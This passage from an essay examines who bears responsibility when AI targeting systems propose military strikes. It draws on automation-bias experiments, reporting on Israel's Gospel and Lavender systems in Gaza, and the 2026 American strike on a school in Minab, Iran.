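| Commander | Set the threshold at seven out of ten and the time limit at three minutes | The software had official approval |
| Analyst | Confirmed the rating | There was no time and no translator |

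Every one of these accounts could be true, since blame does not have to be divided into shares. When two guards both fall asleep and a prisoner escapes, each may be fully to blame, because each could have prevented it. If blame were divided equally, each person here would bear a fifth of it, and each person in a project with 500 contributors would bear 0.2 percent.

Responsibility is harder to assign when each decision was reasonable on its own but the combination was dangerous. For example, a testing official may approve a system for slow work and a commander may then use it for fast work, with neither checking whether the approval still applies. An army can prevent this by making one person responsible for how these decisions fit together and giving that person the authority to stop the system's use. After a wrongful strike, that person could not say that someone else was in charge of the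 time limit. If the army never appointed anyone, its leaders should answer for that.

The people who approve a system may also be unable to foresee the conditions in which it will be used. An enemy might learn to disguise its trucks, or the army might send the software to a city unlike any in the tests. Simpson's argument excuses a commander who follows the instructions, but instructions written a year earlier may not mention the disguise. The commander and her operators may be the first to notice that the system has started making mistakes. If so, some of the responsibility returns to them, because they know something the officials do not.

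The family of someone killed in a strike might learn the date and the type of bomb, but not which version of the software proposed the target, who had approved it or where the commander had set the threshold. A directive would contain much of this, but an army would probably keep it secret. Chomanski cites the political scientist Richard Hanania, who argues that classified information leaves voters, and even many officials, poorly informed about foreign policy. Hanania also reports that in 2010 only ten journalists covered the Pentagon full-time.

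### Whether anyone enforces accountability at the top

Chomanski's main objection to the moral gambit is that armies would rarely enforce it. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike was necessary to prevent an attack on its troops, then admitted it was a tragic mistake. Its investigation found no violation of the law and left any discipline to commanders. Two senior commanders recommended no punishment, and the secretary of defense agreed.

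Perhaps nobody deserved punishment for that strike, and one case cannot show how armies behave in general. Chomanski also relies on a 2014 Amnesty International report, which found a structural problem in American military justice. Investigations depend heavily on soldiers' own accounts of what they did, and commanders then decide whether a case goes to trial, although their own judgement may be in question. The problem would probably be worse for approvals of targeting software, since whoever would have to start an investigation may have approved or requested the system.

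This is a problem for Simpson's view, which excuses the commander who followed the system whether or not anyone holds the officials above her to account. If nobody does, the army can excuse its commanders without the victims gaining anything. The operator's excuse may still be a good one, because she does not become guilty when someone else escapes punishment. But an army that relies on the third view to protect its operators should have to show that it investigates the people who approve its systems.

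Chomanski sees the opposite danger if armies did enforce the gambit. Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) argue that it approves medicines too slowly, because the public blames it for deaths from a bad drug but not for deaths that occur while a good one waits for approval. In the early 1980s, an FDA team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. The team leader's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

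Soldiers can be too cautious for similar reasons. In 1995, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys near Srebrenica while UN peacekeepers were stationed nearby. The UN later gave most of its missions permission to use force to protect civilians, but they have rarely used it. Two international lawyers whom Chomanski quotes say peacekeepers "fear penalties for action rather than for inaction". Chomanski does not claim that this fear was the main cause of the failure at Srebrenica, but an official who would take the blame for every unforeseeable mistake might well refuse to approve a system that would save civilian lives.

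Whether punishing too little or punishing too much is the more urgent problem probably depends on the army, and the American cases suggest that in the United States it is punishing too little. An army can also reduce the danger of punishing too much by judging officials on how carefully they decided, as Santoro recommends, instead of on how the strike turned out. An official who tested a system thoroughly and told its users about its known weaknesses would have to explain a wrongful strike but need not fear punishment for it. An official who approved the same system without asking how much time its operators would have should face consequences, even if no strike had yet gone wrong.

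## What experiments show about people who follow machine recommendations

The three views partly disagree about the factual question of whether an operator short of time and information still judges a proposal or only defers to it. Records of real strikes rarely show which happens, because the operator approves a good proposal either way. Experimenters can tell the two apart by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

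### A simulated engine fire and two real accidents

In an early experiment, published by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in 1992, pilots in a simulator faced an engine fire, and an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 percent complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake. If a quarter of the pilots with the automated checklist would have made this mistake anyway, the checklist accounts for about two thirds of that group's errors.

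Patriot crews made a similar mistake in a real war in 2003, when they trusted automated threat classifications and shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the crews had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong, which suggests strong automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe a more complicated series of human and machine failures. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones failed, and the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

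Military procedures can affect who should answer for deaths that result from following a machine's recommendation. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, point out that procedures may tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They attribute the resulting errors to decisions high in the organisation, not to an individual operator's bias. An outside observer may be unable to tell whether a crew is following such a procedure or has stopped thinking.

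People can also be wrong to reject a machine's output. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. This is an example of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

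### When people can check the advice themselves

Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. An AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave advice, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer.

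Participants switched answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, so participants switched in at most about 46 percent of disagreements. Most people therefore did not follow the advice automatically.

How often participants switched their answers after advice from the AI depended slightly on how much they knew about the technology. The researchers estimate that people with the least AI background switched 20 percent of the time, those with a moderate background 25 percent, and those with the most 16 percent. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits. But switching less is not always better, because some of the advice was right. Results from participants who had done badly in practice rounds support the conclusion better.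 Their accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

Soldiers may respond to AI advice differently from the public, so Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had also attended university. The analysis used only the easier rounds, in which participants could confirm the right answer by looking. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group.

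Those percentages understate how often people deferred, because they appear to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, even those where the advice was right. In a second analysis, which covered only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex and AI background, the rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, so the cadets still did much better.

The cadets may have done better because they were trained, but Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove this. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right against 52 percent for the public. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so members of the public may have been guessing, which would give them little reason to resist advice. The cadets still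 did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

The same experiment's figures for algorithm aversion may be much too high. The researchers reported that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, but they counted every failure to switch as a rejection. The totals suggest that they included rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start, and whom the AI confirmed, would count as averse to algorithms.

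The researchers described some sources of advice as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested. Cadets switched nearly twice as often for the sources described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Switching more often for those sources would be sensible if the description were informative, but in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases. This result bears directly on the deception view because it shows that an official assurance can make soldiers defer more even when the advice is no better.

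It made little difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. In the nine-country sample, people changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human. Some of what looks like deference to machines may therefore be a general willingness to take advice.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues) describes Australian experiments from 2024 in which participants decided whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes. Some participants used software that labelled objects on the screen, for example as a person or a vehicle. In simple scenes where participants were confident in what they saw, the labels had no significant effect, good or bad. The researchers conclude that some of the worry about such software is premature and some of the optimism may be unfounded.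 But the software only labelled what participants could already see, whereas an AI targeting system may propose a man as a target because of phone records that the operator has never read.

### When the evidence is no longer available

People defer to a machine much more when they cannot recheck the evidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

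| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the online drone experiment, participants whom the robot contradicted ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8 percent of the relevant rounds. Even if only half of that advice contradicted their first answer, they gave way to it less than one time in five. One likely reason for the gap is that the cadets could look at the aircraft's wings, while the drone participants had to rely on a fading memory. The experiments also differ in many other ways, so this may not explain the whole gap. An operator who has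 a score but no access to the data behind it is more like the drone participants.

Their deference may have been rational, since it can make sense to defer to a source that is more often right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at this task at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly when it had given them no evidence of its accuracy and had told them it was fallible.

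Nobody forced these participants to defer. They had no superior and no quota, and they could study the image without its symbol for as long as they liked. In the laboratory experiment, the robot also told participants that the final decision was theirs. Frequent deference in a real targeting cell therefore does not by itself show that its operators had no choice. However, the experimenters concealed that the robot's opinions were random, so participants were misled about its reliability, as an operator might be if a contractor exaggerated a system's accuracy.

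The robot also raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100 when it agreed with them and they kept their answer, although its agreement meant nothing. An operator could therefore honestly tell an inquiry that they had been confident about a target, even though part of that confidence came from the system. In the laboratory, participants who gave way to the robot had started out less confident (about 49 points) than those who held firm (about 66).

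Whether the machine looked human made little difference. Participants changed their identification in 68 percent of disagreements with an animated humanoid and in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. A military system's plain display would therefore probably not protect operators from overtrust.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. The participants were students and people recruited online, no one was actually killed, and a system that performed at random would probably not pass an army's tests. A good system would be right in many of its disagreements with people, so deferring to it would do less harm.

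### Time pressure

Experiments on haste have given people even less time than the three minutes Christo's analyst had. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two that used civilian or general tasks. In one, people screened X-rays of luggage in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They performed worse with less time, whether or not they had a decision-support system, and those who had one agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations. In the other, people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They caught fewer mistakes in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

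These results support the claim that speed weakens review, but they do not show how much time an army needs to allow. Someone given 25 seconds instead of 12 may be able to read the screen, and with an hour instead of three minutes they may be able to call a translator.

Salatino and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. Acting as drone operators, the participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. In some scenes, an attack was clearly either justified or ruled out. In the morally difficult scenes, attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops.

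Participants attacked in 96 percent of the clear cases for attack, 2 percent of the clear cases against it and 60 percent of the hard cases. The researchers expected haste to make people rely more on the AI, but they report no significant effect of haste or AI advice on how often participants attacked. This result does not rule out more deference, because the overall attack rate stays the same if AI advice leads one participant to attack and another not to. To detect deference, the researchers would have needed to report how often participants followed the AI, especially when it was wrong.

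### Experience and the system's record

The evidence is mixed on whether experience helps operators resist bad advice. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though inexperienced ones were more likely to follow the advice. In a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, however, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. People who have long used a system that usually gives a warning may learn to assume that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

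The West Point experiment did not test for this second kind of mistake, an omission error, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The cadets' good results therefore do not show that they would notice a school beside a target if the system had not marked it. Jovchevski and colleagues also report that automation bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis. Operators may thus defer more to a screen that proposes a strike than to one that only displays the same intelligence.

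An automated system's good record can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a military system may therefore make its operators worse at catching the mistakes that remain, though the improvement can still be worthwhile. If a system makes 10 mistakes in 100 proposals and operators catch half, five get through. If a better system makes only two and operators catch neither, two get through. Fewer people die by mistake with the better system, but its operators' review does nothing to reduce the number.

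Visible mistakes can have the opposite effect. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research in which people who had seen an algorithm make errors discounted or avoided its advice, even though it clearly outperformed human judgement. The drone participants never learned who had been right, so they could not lose trust in the robot for this reason. Operators may be in the same position if nobody tells them what investigators found after a strike.

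### Advice on moral questions

A system may influence how an operator weighs lives as well as what they believe about a target. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, another 2025 experiment by Salatino's team, cadets played drone operators with no AI support, an aggressive AI or a conservative one. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally hard scenes. Whoever decides how cautious such a system is may therefore affect many approvals without seeing a target, which supports holding that person accountable too.

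*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) examined how people respond to advice from an adviser they know well. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked in a command exercise with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. Sacrificing all the soldiers would mean about six million deaths, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. The cadets made a choice, received advice to minimise total deaths and chose again. They then received advice to protect civilians instead, and chose a third time.

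After the first advice, 49 percent of the cadets with a robot adviser and 48 percent of those with a human adviser changed their answer. The human group had only 21 cadets, too few to reliably detect a difference of 20 percentage points, so the study does not establish that the two were equally persuasive. Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer, 28 changed it again after the second advice, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

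Most of the cadets' explanations gave reasons about the case, for instance that fewer people would die or that soldiers had signed up to fight. No more than 8 percent amounted to saying that they were just following the adviser. Tossell and colleagues infer that the advice changed how cadets weighed moral considerations and that the cadets were not obeying blindly. That is plausible, but people do not always know what changed their minds, and some cadets may have found their reasons after moving towards the advice. An inquiry faces the same difficulty when an operator gives a sensible justification for a strike that the system proposed.

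The experiment also had no control group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The advice was an open moral argument, and one cadet dismissed it by writing, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." An operator would find it harder to dispute a value judgement hidden in a targeting threshold.

### Whether operators still feel responsible

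In the Brussels experiment on haste, participants rated how responsible they felt for each decision on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 75 without AI and 69 with it. It was 73 when participants had 15 seconds to decide and 71 when they had 4. These differences were statistically significant but small, and participants with AI advice still felt largely responsible. The experiment on aggressive and conservative AIs also found that both kinds of AI made cadets feel less responsible.

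People asked how responsible they feel may give the answer that sounds right. Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an event through one's own action. People tend to judge the time between an action and its result as shorter when they feel they caused the result. In the 2012 paper *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, participants' estimates of this time gradually lengthened as automation increased, and their stated feeling of control changed as well.

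The two measures do not always agree. The cadets with an aggressive or conservative AI said they felt less responsible, but the indirect measure showed a stronger sense of agency in morally hard scenes. PsyPost's *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* reports a similar disagreement in a simple computer task. People said they had less control when an artificial partner could also act, but their time estimates suggested a stronger sense of agency. Neither measure shows how responsible someone really is, because a commander who feels nothing after ordering an unlawful strike is still accountable for it, and a soldier may feel guilty about an accident that nobody could have prevented.

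The military environment, as well as the software, may affect how operators respond to a machine's recommendations. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* compared junior cadets with civilians in a task without AI. Civilians showed a weaker sense of agency when following orders than when choosing freely. Cadets showed a weak sense of agency in both cases, which the researchers attribute to the military environment rather than to the kind of person who joins. If the same is true of operators, some may feel that they are carrying out an order when they approve a target, even if they are free to reject it. They would then be less likely to reject targets, and the army that trained them would be partly responsible for that.

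## What the wars in Gaza and Iran show about time and information

Some operators who feel they are carrying out an order when they approve a target may be right. Israeli intelligence officers have said that in Gaza their superiors told them to treat Lavender's output much like an order. Their accounts are mainly about how little checking the operators did. In the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile hit a primary school that a military database still listed as a naval facility. That case is mainly about bad information, and AI's part in it is still unclear.

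### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli officers spoke to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about the army's targeting software for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. His November 2023 article described Gospel, which proposes buildings to attack, and one from April 2024 described Lavender, which rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. His account of Lavender relies on six anonymous officers who served in the war.

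Aviv Kochavi, who commanded the Israeli military until January 2023, said in an interview that the military used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. In the war of May 2021, he said, Gospel produced 100 a day, and the military attacked half of them. Gospel's output was about 730 times the old rate, but that alone does not show that nobody had time to check the targets. Twenty reviewers working 12 hours a day would have more than two hours for each of 100 targets.

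The claims about hurried review come from the anonymous officers and concern Lavender, which they said marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. By their account, about two weeks into the war the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90 percent were correct, and approved the list for general use. After that, officers spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the suspect was a man. The armed groups have no female fighters, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

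This check could find only one kind of mistake, a target who was not a man. According to the officers, Lavender also marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Any man among them would pass the check, however long the officer spent on it. More time would have helped only if officers had looked at the intelligence behind the rating, which they said the army did not require.

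If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, but the true number could be quite different. If the sample had 300 names, for example, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent because of chance alone. One officer also said that the number of suspects changed with the score the army required. Lowering that score adds weaker cases, so a sample taken before the change would understate the error rate after it.

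The error rate also leaves out mistakes about where a person was. A second system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. Officers said the bombing sometimes came hours later without a fresh check, and killed families after the man had left.

Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours of work. At five minutes each, it would take about 3,100 hours, which 50 analysts on 12-hour shifts could finish in a little over five days. At an hour each, they would need about two months. The list kept changing, and the army may have needed those analysts elsewhere, but it could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each name. One officer recalled superiors constantly demanding more targets, which would make this a case of induced scarcity of time.

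Some of the officers defended the practice. One argued that in a war there is no time to investigate every junior suspect, and that an army has to accept the machine's errors. Another trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The second argument is partly persuasive, since many of the people available to review targets in October 2023 were grieving or angry. That supports adding a machine's judgement to theirs, but it doesn't justify no longer looking at the evidence.

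The Israeli military disputes much of this. It has described Gospel as a tool for producing targets quickly, but in response to the Lavender article, it said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

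The military's reply and the officers' accounts contradict each other about what Lavender does. They conflict less about the review, because an army can have a directive that requires independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on a name. Superiors should answer for it if they waived the directive, and officers should if they ignored it on their own initiative. The military's denial that a machine identifies militants also puts more blame on the individual analyst, because every wrongly identified man would then be the analyst's own mistake.

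### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior American officials who said that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. The software company Palantir makes Maven, and the version in use contained Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days.

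The first figure counts proposals and the second counts strikes. Neither shows how many proposals commanders rejected or how many of the 3,000 targets came from Maven. A thousand proposals in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but the time available for each also depends on how many people reviewed them. However, the Journal warned that the Pentagon had underfunded the mechanisms for human review.

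Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has demonstrated how Maven identifies a possible target and moves it into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff previously moved detections by hand through eight or nine systems, KTVZ reports. In written testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) credited the wider use of AI with cutting the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours. Much of the time saved may have come from reducing clerical work rather than from shortening reviews.

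Admiral Brad Cooper, who directed the American campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said in a video that AI helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. Newswav also quotes his assurance that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", which is similar to one Kathleen Hicks gave in 2023.

### The school at Minab

Satellite images from 2013 show the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, in the southern Iranian city of Minab, inside the same compound as a Revolutionary Guard base. By 2016 a wall divided them. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis for these dates and places the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation. *Old intelligence and AI?* (Newswav) reports that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

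In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The Los Angeles Times found that nobody had linked the tool to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder's summary of the findings, staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

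Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform also contained general alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that senior officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. CNN's sources are anonymous, and their account does not establish whether the person who approved this target saw an alert.

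At about 10:45 a.m. on Saturday 28 February, the first day of the Iranian working week, missiles hit the area. At least six precise strikes landed inside the naval compound, and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly. Centcom had created the coordinates from the outdated information.

Death counts differ, partly because some include only children. A Washington Post report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried on 11 March gave one of the higher early figures.

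| Reported by | Whose figure | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The New Arab | Iranian state media | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Livingstone | UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | The Washington Post | At least 175 people |
| CIGI | The think tank's commentary | At least 157 people, most of them students |
| The Decoder | An estimate in its account of the strike | 120 children |

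The table lists 168 once as the number of children killed and once as the total number of people killed, so one of these reports may have confused the two. In every count, most or many of the dead were children.

### Old data or too little time

Some people first suspected that AI was responsible for the deadly strike on a school in Iran, partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic had just had a public dispute. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) then reported that humans had made the mistake, citing former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also blames the Pentagon, whether or not AI was used in targeting.

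Other writers put more weight on speed. CIGI's commentary uses the strike to argue that shorter targeting cycles turn human judgement into a procedure. On Democracy Now!, the AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf described military AI as a chain of algorithms whose flaws feed into one another, and warned that people tend to accept the result without corroborating it. A chain of three algorithms, each right 95 percent of the time with independent errors, is right only about 86 percent of the time.

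The same evidence can look different under each explanation.

| Evidence | If the cause was human error with old data | If the process was too fast to catch the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The database entry was years out of date | This was the mistake, and people made it long before the war | The error was old, but a slower process might have found it |
| Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry | Reviewers missed it even without a war to hurry them | This is hard to explain by speed |
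| Officials reportedly ignored warnings for "expediency" | People decided to take the risk | The pressure to move quickly led them to take it |
| Maven suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day | This is irrelevant if the school was already on a list | Each target got less attention |

The failed reviews are strong evidence that speed did not create the error. But if CNN's sources are right, haste removed one of the last chances to find it, so both explanations can be partly true. The haste may have had little to do with software, since officials who wanted to start a war on a particular date could have ignored the same warnings while working from a paper list.

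Nobody has established that AI selected the school. Maven proposed targets on the day the school was hit, but planners could have taken the site from the old database without using AI. When reporters asked whether AI had a role, Centcom declined to comment because of the investigation. The denial by Albergotti's sources does not settle the matter, because they spoke in March, before the investigators had submitted their findings.

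An optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, could have caught the mistake. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it began vetting them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. If Centcom skipped it, whoever decided to do so has a lot to explain. If Centcom vetted the school and still missed the change, the main question is which sources the vetters consulted.

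Minab also casts doubt on the idea that an AI targeting system has better information than its operator. A system that combines many sources may hold far more information than any person and still lack the fact that matters most. Here an analyst had recorded that fact, and anyone could have found signs of it online. If Maven used the official database, it would have reproduced the database's error, and could have made it more convincing by displaying it beside accurate data about the base next door.

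Old imagery cannot be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images. Those would date from about 2019, when the wall had stood for around three years and the play area for at least two. If the report is right, the images may have shown that the building was no longer part of the base, and nobody noticed or acted on it.

An officer who approved the site may still have had a reasonable excuse, because armies keep an official database so that officers do not have to research every building themselves. Relying on it is also deference, though to a database entry rather than an AI's recommendation. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, argues that nothing excuses the command as a whole for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could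 barely find people to do it. Decisions the armed forces made long before the war therefore contributed to the shortage of reviewers.

### The investigations and the September hearing

One of CNN's sources said that American officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told 60 Minutes on 8 March only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians. A few days later, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a formal investigation had begun.

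This was an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, in which a commander appoints someone to establish the facts and recommend what to do. A general from outside the chain of command of those involved led it. A second article in Lawfare quoted an unnamed official as saying the investigation would determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened".

The investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. On 19 May, Centcom's commander told legislators that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). At the start of July, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released any findings (Frankel, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, 2026). Legislators publicly demanded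 the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

An official blamed the delay on the need to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The history of the database makes that plausible, but CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported on 16 July that leaders had held off ordering the standard intelligence review that would help explain those failures. Centcom had by then held the findings for about three months, according to the text that Egypt Independent republished. Centcom had also planned the strike, so choosing an outside general did not make the process fully independent.

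On 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported their concern that the software can outpace the people meant to check it. This appears to have been the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation.

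Its five witnesses were:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston

The commission entered Abraham's article on Lavender into the record. Human Rights Watch had already argued in a briefing for UN talks that the issue goes beyond choosing targets. According to its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), militaries are also bringing AI into decisions about what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

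No witness at the hearing represented the Pentagon, Centcom or Palantir. Congress could learn about the dangers of AI targeting, but nobody who had planned or approved the strike on Minab had to explain it there.

### What a better review would have required

In Gaza, longer reviews would have achieved little unless officers also had to examine the evidence. A short look at recent satellite images might have been enough in Minab. The images would not have shown what happened inside every building, but they could have drawn attention to a walled-off site with a play area. Spending ten minutes on such images for each of 3,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one 12-hour day for about 42 analysts. The United States helped choose when the war with Iran began, so it could have done this work beforehand.

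Neither case gives much support to the view that operators must defer because they have been deceived. The Israeli officer who felt like a "stamp of approval" knew how little the review added. In the American case, the targeting platform reportedly displayed a warning that some of the intelligence was old. An operator who never saw that warning could still have been misled about a target, but senior officials who saw it and went ahead knew they were taking a risk.

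Both cases give more support to holding commanders and officials accountable. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, Israeli commanders decided that 20 seconds and one simple check were enough, and American officials decided not to re-verify old entries. Individual operators may share the blame. An Israeli officer who approved dozens of names a day knew some were probably wrong, but the American who approved the school may have had no particular reason to doubt its entry.

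The Israeli military can discipline officers quickly. In April 2024, it dismissed two officers and reprimanded others within days of a strike that killed seven aid workers from the charity World Central Kitchen. It did not attribute that strike to Lavender. The accounts of Lavender mostly describe a general practice, without the dates and addresses that would let an investigator match a junior suspect's death to the officer who approved it. The military also denies that the practice existed, so it is unlikely to look for those officers or for the commanders who set the rules.

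The date, place and weapon of the Minab strike are known, but by mid-July the Pentagon had not publicly identified anyone accountable for it. On 29 October, the senior Democrats on two House committees requested a closed briefing on the use of AI in military operations. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they asked about supplier contracts and which AI-related documents the government keeps. If the military kept Maven's logs from 28 February, investigators could find out whether Maven proposed the school as a target and what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen.

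## Whether the law holds an operator who relied on the system liable

Logs could show what an operator saw, but a court would also need to know what the operator believed and which risks they knew about. An attack can break the law of war even if nobody involved committed a crime. *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (Boothby, 2026) concludes that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects. The strike would be a war crime only if someone intentionally directed it at civilians or civilian objects with the required knowledge.

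### The duty to verify a target

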